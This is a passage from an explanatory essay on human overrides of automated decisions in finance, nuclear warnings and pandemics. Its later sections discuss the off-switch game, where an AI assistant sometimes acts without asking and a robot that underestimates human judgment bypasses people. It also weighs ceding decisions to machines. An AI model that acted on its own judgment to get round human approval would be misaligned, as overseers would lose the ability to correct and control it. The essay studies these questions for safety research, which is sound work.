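An action can also be harder to reverse than it looks. Health officials could stop the 1976 vaccinations in a day, but Sencer and Millar observe that a programme is harder to change or stop once it becomes a presidential initiative. Ford had announced the vaccination programme on television with famous scientists beside him. An official who acts on a hunch should therefore say at the start what finding, or how many weeks without new cases, would end the action.

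## Market crashes: when the best override is a pause

A trading halt ends automatically, so nobody has to decide what evidence would justify ending it. The person who orders it doesn't need to know whether prices are right, either. But a halt helps only with a sudden market crash, which can be over before anyone knows what caused it. It doesn't help with the other disaster people call a crash, a financial crisis in which banks fail or their lenders withdraw their money. Such crises usually build up over years, and history contains dozens of examples.

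### Learning from other countries' crises

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) combined records from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 and found that financial crises are more predictable than some policymakers believe. Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 crisis, have all described such crises as largely unpredictable. A crisis began in about 4% of the years in the data. At that rate, one country's records for the whole period would contain only two or three crises, while the combined records contained 50.

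The researchers looked for booms in which debt and prices rose together. A country was in the "red zone" if two things had happened over the previous three years:

- Business or household debt, relative to the size of the economy, had grown faster than in 80% of all the cases.
- Share prices (for business debt) or house prices (for household debt) had grown faster than in two-thirds of them.

A crisis followed within three years in 45% of the business cases and 37% of the household cases, compared with about 7% in normal times. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The results were similar when the researchers ended the analysis before 2008 or set the thresholds using only data available at the time.

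As with any alarm, a stricter definition gave fewer false warnings and missed more crises:

| Warning | Crises it preceded | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Both sectors in the red zone | 7 of 44 | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Either sector in the red zone | 32 of 50 | 61 of 170 (36%) |
| Either sector in a looser "yellow zone" | 41 of 50 | 103 of 515 (20%) |

The last column counts each year in each country separately, so a long boom can produce several warnings. The 50 crises also provide less evidence than 50 independent crises would, because many countries had their booms at the same time and entered crisis together in 2007 or 2008.

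A red-zone warning in either sector had appeared in the three years before 64% of crises, and before 21% of the years in which no crisis began:

likelihood ratio = 0.64 / 0.21 ≈ 3

That is far lower than the Belgian doctors' 25, but it matters because crises have a higher base rate than most of the dangers in earlier sections. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should ignore such warnings only if they think acting on a false alarm is extremely costly. They note that economic growth was close to normal after false alarms. But this is weak evidence that acting would cost little, because it doesn't show what would have happened if governments had restricted lending in response to those alarms.

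A person could also catch some crises that the method misses. Seven of the nine crises that even the yellow zone missed came soon after an earlier crisis, when debt and prices were no longer booming. An official who knows that a country's banks are still weak has a good reason to override a reassuring result, and colleagues can check that reason.

Machine learning might find more complicated patterns in the same records, but the evidence is mixed. In *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction* (2020), Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England found that machine-learning models mostly beat a standard statistical model on data from 17 countries. In *Does Machine Learning Help Us Predict Banking Crises?* (2019), Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz found the opposite. Their machine-learning models fitted past crises very closely, as flexible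 models easily can when there are only a few dozen, but did worse than the standard model on later ones.

Even a good model would give mostly false alarms. Suppose one catches 80% of crises a year ahead and raises a false alarm in 20% of other years. With crises beginning in 4% of years:

chance that an alarm is right = (0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

Halving the false alarms would raise this only to 25%. Officials who doubt such an alarm usually have months to examine it, so they don't have to choose between the model and a hunch.

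### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 there was far less time. The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official timeline, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds when the selling ended. In New York time:

- **2:32 p.m.** In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
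- **2:32 to 2:45.** It sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, passed many contracts back and forth. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster.
- **2:45:28.** Orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds.
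- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise, although the program kept selling until 2:51.
- **3:08.** The E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the fall.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. The market could collapse without any program malfunctioning, because these traders and the other short-term middlemen never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined and couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000.

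During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return. CME Group owns the exchange, so it had an interest in that explanation, and a single recovery can't prove it. But the timing fits, and so does the fact that some individual shares and funds, which had no similar pause across all exchanges, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

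A person could do very little in those five seconds. According to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or more. Someone relying on them could have spent the whole pause looking at prices from before it began. Some traders feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Traders who switched from automated to manual trading could handle only a few securities.

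An experienced trader could have noticed that prices were falling unusually fast without any obvious news. That would have been a good reason to pause trading, but it wouldn't have shown whether the fall was a mistake. The best opportunity for human judgment came before 2:32, while the fund company was choosing how to sell. It could have used a broker, entered the orders by hand, or given the program a minimum price.

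### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had more time on 1 August 2012 and still failed to stop its own software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders activated the old program. It could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

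Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their screen didn't show the limit or sound an alarm. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion.

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. They had misjudged the cause, but they could have disconnected the system without knowing what was wrong. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

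The threshold rule from section 7 suggests how little certainty they needed. Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. Suppose disconnecting for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business if nothing was wrong, and saved $100 million if something was:

threshold = 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

A feeling that the account looked odd would have been enough reason for an employee to disconnect. People can learn this kind of intuition from ordinary days, and the result of the pause would have been easy to check.

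### Overrides decided in advance

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops trading when prices move by a set amount. People choose this override in advance, when they have time to think, so nobody has to judge the danger or find the courage to act during a crash. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, American exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10% in five minutes. The SEC expected the pause to allow time for buyers to arrive and for trading to settle at a reasonable price.

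The United States also has circuit breakers for the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, 7% falls stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the pause, and on the 16th it closed down 12%. A pause can correct a temporary shortage of buyers, but it can't change bad news, and much of the news in March 2020 was bad.

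Critics argue that circuit breakers can cause selling because traders rush to get out before trading halts, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose being unable to sell during a halt would cost a trader 3%, while selling now costs 1%. Selling now is better on average if the chance of a halt is above one-third. Traders who expect others to sell therefore have a reason to sell too, and their selling brings on the halt, but the same traders can all wait if they expect calm.

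The best-known example is from China, where a new rule in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market reached both limits. On 7 January it reached both within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

China's experience doesn't show that all circuit breakers make crashes worse. Investors already had reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The two limits were also only two percentage points apart, so traders who came back after the first pause had good reason to fear a second. The first two American limits are six points apart, and the market never reached the second one in March 2020. The comparison suggests that limits should be set far apart, though two cases from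 different emergencies can't prove it.

The length of the pause also matters. Advisers to the American regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that they worried it could be too short if major news broke. Five seconds may be enough for computers to send new orders, but people need longer to find out what has happened.

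### When AI systems trade

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, when people need it most. Each crisis differs from the last, so a system has little to learn from. In the slides for *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) puts the frequency at one crisis every 43 years. Danielsson adds that financial data mostly describe ordinary conditions and don't show how large trades would affect the supply of buyers and sellers.

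Combining many countries' records still helps, because debt booms share a mechanism. At one crisis every 43 years in each country, 42 countries would have about one a year between them. Those crises can show that another country's financial system is fragile, much as storms elsewhere helped AI models predict Dubai's rain. They are much less help in predicting what will set off the next panic, or which bank's lenders will leave first.

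The other danger is that AI systems will react alike. If many firms use similar models and data, their systems may all start selling at the same moment. As with the magnet effect, each sale can be sensible for the firm that makes it, but together the sales can cause the crash that every firm feared. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make crises faster and more severe. They also warn that trading halts may fail if AI systems anticipate them. A system that had learned the Chinese rule could start selling at a 3% fall, long before most people thought about the limit.

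Their argument comes from a theoretical model, so it shows how AI could worsen a crisis but not how likely that is. Official bodies share some of the concern. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked much of the data they needed. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, includes similar positions and faster selling among the current concerns, but argues for focusing on the few basic weaknesses behind them. One is debt, which regulators can measure well before a panic starts.

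### A trader's gut feeling

Intuition is a poor guide to picking shares (Section 2), and traders who say they can feel a crash coming get even worse feedback, because a forecast can change what happens. If a famous investor predicts a crash and thousands of people sell, prices may fall because of the prediction. The investor then looks right, like the physician who infected the patients he expected to fall ill. As with pandemics, a warning can also prevent the event and then look like a false alarm. The more governments restrict lending because of red-zone warnings, the harder it becomes to tell whether the warnings still work.

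Even if forecasts had no effect, luck would produce some impressive records. Suppose 1,000 traders have no skill at all, but each has a 10% chance of happening to sell just before any given crash. After two crashes:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

Ten traders will have escaped both crashes, and they will probably be richer and more confident than the other 990, and appear on television more often. Others will have predicted a crash every year until one happened. An official who wants advice from someone who foresaw the last crash should first ask that person for a list of the crashes they predicted that didn't happen.

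## Dividing authority when neither side can be scored

We can ask a trader who claims to foresee crashes about the predictions that failed. But an official choosing between an officer's doubt and a warning system's report during a nuclear alert has no record of how either one handled a real attack. Philosophers have long argued about how far to rely on someone else's judgment, and their main answers are to adopt it outright, to weigh it with other evidence, or to settle on a view halfway between it and your own. All three require some knowledge of how reliable the other party is.

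### Replace, weigh or split the difference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces a person's own reasons for acting instead of just adding to them. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applied the same idea to belief. On this view, called *preemption*, a patient who recognises a doctor as an authority should believe the diagnosis because the doctor does, and should stop counting her own reasons for or against it.

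The usual argument for preemption relies on track records. Suppose a system gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, you get 70% right, and your errors are independent. You and the system will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the system will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. Unless you can pick out the other seven, overriding the system makes you less accurate.

That argument works only if we know both percentages, or at least have good grounds for thinking that one is higher. Zagzebski's own condition is that you conscientiously judge that following the authority is more likely to give you beliefs that survive your later reflection. A patient can reasonably judge this about a doctor, but it is much harder to judge about a system that warns of nuclear attacks.

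Jennifer Lackey and other philosophers think an authority's opinion should carry a lot of weight but not erase everything else, since even an excellent authority may not know something that you know. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that this danger is greater with AI, because people may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know. Lange proposes that a person should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

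- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The person has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the person should defer. In everyday use, this is close to preemption with a list of exceptions. For rare events such as nuclear attacks, the first exception applies from the start, because nobody has validated a warning system on a real one. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for default deference even in more ordinary work. But the officer hasn't been validated on real attacks either, so withholding deference from the system is no reason to trust the officer instead.

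The exception for new evidence is more useful, because people can check whether it applies without knowing the outcome. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) suggests that when you have evidence that a "guru", an adviser you trust completely, lacks, you should believe what you expect the guru would believe if given that evidence. With a language model, you can often type in the extra fact and ask again. A missile-warning system may have no way to take in a technician's phone call, so the officer has to work out what difference the call should make.

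Splitting the difference makes sense when two people are equally good judges. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they have been equally good at this in the past, neither has a reason to favour their own answer. Elga defends this position, called the *equal weight view*. According to Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, the view holds that your confidence that you are right after a disagreement should equal the confidence you would have had beforehand that you would be right in such a case. Elga extends the view to better and worse judges, so the weights needn't be equal.

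Elga's argument for the equal weight view applies to overrides. Suppose an officer and a system disagree about ten alarms and nobody learns who was right. If the officer could count each disagreement as the system's mistake, ten disagreements would make the officer feel like the better judge, without any new information about either of them. Engineers who count every override as a human error make the same mistake in reverse.

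Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out who reasoned correctly. If one friend added up the bill properly, the numbers on the bill still support that answer. The friends can settle their dispute by rechecking the numbers, but rechecking can't settle a dispute over how a real attack would look.

Not knowing which of two judges is better is also different from knowing that they are equal. An official who knows nothing about either may reasonably start by weighting them equally, but one fact, such as a recent sensor fault, could change that.

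### Two opinions, or one opinion twice

Even if two judges are equally reliable, it matters a great deal whether they have separate evidence. Suppose a danger has a base rate of 1%, and each judge raises the estimate to 10% after looking at the evidence. That takes a likelihood ratio of:

(1 / 9) / (1 / 99) = 11

If their evidence is independent, both ratios count:

odds of danger = (1 / 99) × 11 × 11 ≈ 1.22

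That is a chance of about 55%. If they relied on the same evidence, it counts once and the chance is still 10%. If they shared half their evidence (measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio), the chance is about 27%. Averaging the two opinions would give 10% in all three cases.

A language model and a health official usually share some evidence before either assesses an outbreak, because the model was trained on human writing that includes many of the papers the official has read. If the model's warning and the official's worry about a new virus both rest on the same well-known paper reporting that related viruses spread easily, a minister learns little more from their agreement than from the paper.

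They share even more once the official has read the model's answer. Suppose the official's evidence is independent of the model's and would alone have raised the estimate from 1% to only 3%. The official sees the model's 10% and reports 10% too. A minister who treats the two reports as independent will get 55%, and one who treats them as the same will get 10%. Combining the two sets of evidence correctly gives about 25%, but the minister can't work that out from two reports of 10%. So the official should write down an estimate, and the reasons for it, before looking at the model's.

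If the person and the model have different evidence, choosing between them can waste some of it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) describes a problem like the following diagnosis. A patient has one of four equally likely illnesses. The model uses vital signs to narrow them down to two, and the doctor uses the patient's account to narrow them down to a different two. Each alone is right half the time, and choosing which one to follow before seeing both clues does no better. But only one illness fits both clues, so anyone who has both is always right. The doctor should therefore tell the model what the patient said, or get the vital signs from it, before anyone decides who has the final say.

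### Sending the case to whoever is likelier to be right

Sometimes the person and the model can't pool their evidence, or still disagree after doing so. Computer scientists have developed rules for deciding which cases a model should pass to a person. In a version C. K. Chow studied in 1970, the model incurs a fixed penalty for declining to answer. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it gives its answer at least a 90% probability of being correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this rule is no longer optimal when the model's probabilities contain errors, and nobody can thoroughly check those probabilities for rare events.

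A fixed penalty for passing a case to a person also doesn't account for how good the person is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. They call their alternative *learning to defer*, because the model learns the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own.

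Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is when all errors are equally bad. The model should pass a case to the person if:

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the model's best answer is right

Suppose the model is 70% sure that a scan is clear. It should pass the scan to a radiologist if radiologists are right about 85% of similar scans, but keep it if they are right about only 60%. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the rule for passing cases on together, so that training can focus the model on cases that people get wrong.

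For each training case, their method needs the model's input, the person's answer and the true answer. Hospitals can collect all three for lung scans, and courts can for defendants whom judges release. A missile-warning centre could collect sensor readings and officers' judgments from thousands of nights, but the true answer would be "no attack" every time. Training a rule on those nights could show whether the model or the officers raise fewer false alarms, but not which of them would miss an attack.

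### What is left without answers

Even without true answers, a system can refer a case to a person when the case looks unlike its training data or when several models, run separately, disagree. It can also withhold advice when its confidence is low, which researchers call *abstention*.

These signals can show that the model may be unreliable, but they don't show that the person's judgment is any better. A sensor pattern that nobody has seen before is new to the officer too. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are safe to rely on either. Five cyclone models all underestimated Hurricane Lee (section 3).

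In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested when low confidence is a useful reason to abstain. If a confidence score works, a system should be more accurate when it answers only the cases it is more confident about. This mostly held when the problem was a lack of data, as when a shop knows little about a new customer. It was much less dependable when the world had changed. On film ratings from a later period than the training data, a score based on the number of past ratings failed three times, as often as abstaining at random. Scores based on disagreement between models or on how recent the data were failed only once or twice.

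Doku also tested detectors trained to spot exceptional cases. They ranked an exceptional case above an ordinary one about 71% of the time in the training data and about 62% of the time in new data, where guessing would give 50%. Film ratings are very different from missile warnings, but rare events also occur in conditions that differ from the training data. Doku recommends testing a confidence score on labelled cases that the model hasn't seen, but rare events lack such cases.

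Abstention also changes how people respond to the advice they do get. In October 2026, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, reported an experiment with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so their situation was a little like that of someone watching for a rare event. One group got advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available." The researchers chose those two occasions at random, and all the advice was sound. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions:

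| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as most expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among everyone else was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. People's responses depended on how expert they thought they were rather than on how accurate their first answers were.

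Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice, rather than making them more interested. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but not when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to reduced mental effort, because the experts had fewer recommendations to compare with their own opinions. But in their analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained.

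Accepting more of the advice helped here because the advice was always good. But the AI abstained at random, which revealed nothing about the quality of its advice, so people changed how much they deferred for reasons unrelated to its reliability. The same could happen to officers who never find out whether a system is right about real attacks. A warning system also needs to make it obvious when it is abstaining, because an officer could easily mistake a lack of advice for an all-clear.

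### When the machine has to decide whether to defer

A machine faces the same choice in reverse when it can either act by itself or wait for a person's permission. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this choice with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

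If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, because the robot learns which from the person's decision. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. The average results are:

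- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Waiting is best only if the error rate, e, is below 6/14, or about 43%. Waiting is worth 4.6 when e is 10% and −1 when e is 50%. If the person approves everything, waiting has the same average result as acting at once, which is −2.

The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the person has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the action has a 90% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the person's error rate, so waiting is better only if e is below about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

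Nobody has measured e for a rare event. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the best choice depends on only five statistics. Someone still has to estimate those statistics. If the robot does, its estimate of human judgment determines whether people keep control, and a robot that underestimates that judgment will bypass them.

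The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant wants to run code that deletes some files. Only the person knows which operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

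| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So under the best plan, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational. This happens because neither can tell the other what they know. If either could share everything they know, the other could safely make every decision.

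Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant gains nothing by asking a person for input if it already knows everything relevant that the person knows. An officer whose only evidence is the system's own summary has nothing relevant to tell the system. Unless the officer has a separate source of evidence, the case for giving them the final say has to rest on something other than the accuracy of their judgment.

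### Reasons for a human final say that don't depend on accuracy

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and people to be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These reasons are not about whether people make better forecasts than AI.

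*Accountability* means that someone has to answer for a decision. If a minister decides whether to close schools, a court can question the minister and voters can remove them from office. Neither is possible with a forecasting model. Courts and voters can hold its developer or the official who adopted it responsible, but only if the law makes clear which of them is responsible.

*Legitimacy*, the right to decide for everyone else, is especially important when people disagree about which error is worse. An AI system may estimate the chance of a pandemic better than any official, but that doesn't settle how much lost schooling is worth accepting to prevent a death. Elected governments have a claim to make that choice because the public can vote them out.

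The case for *correctability* is that people should be able to stop or change a system in case it has a fault nobody has found yet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quotes a letter in which the institute also wrote, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. An off switch can be worthwhile even if the person using it is generally no more accurate than the system. But someone has to notice the fault in time, and a missile launch can't be corrected afterward.

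None of these reasons requires a person to approve every action. An exchange's governing body can choose a rule for trading halts, answer for it and change it later, while a computer applies it within a second. Nuclear powers have gone further by reserving a particular decision for people. Burnham's principle allows either approach, so it doesn't settle who should decide in a given emergency.

One objection to giving a human the final say is that the person can get the blame without having any real power. The Patriot crews in section 8 had no way to check the software's answer in time. Holding such a crew responsible does little for accountability, because the people who designed and approved the arrangement avoid responsibility. To have real power, an operator needs enough time, some evidence that didn't come from the system, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. An organisation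 that can't provide these should itself take responsibility for the machine's decisions.

The other objection is that people will die unnecessarily if the machine is better. For everyday decisions, this can be decisive. If a system misdiagnoses 2% of 10,000 serious cases and doctors who overrule it misdiagnose 3%, keeping the doctors in charge means 100 more patients are misdiagnosed, and holding someone accountable does little to help them.

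For a rare event, nobody knows which side is better, so the cost of human control is uncertain too. Suppose that letting a machine manage the first month of a pandemic would save 10,000 lives if it is better than the officials, and cost 10,000 if it is worse. If the two are equally likely, the average difference is zero, and accountability and legitimacy can reasonably decide the matter. If the machine is 70% likely to be better, the average cost of keeping the officials in charge is:

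0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 10,000 = 4,000 lives

Anyone who still wants the officials to decide has to say that accountability, legitimacy and correctability are worth that many lives. Some will say so, particularly if they fear that a government couldn't take the power back afterwards. Others will want the government to hand over some decisions in advance, with limits and an end date. This second group would have to defend the 70% figure, which no record of past pandemics could confirm.
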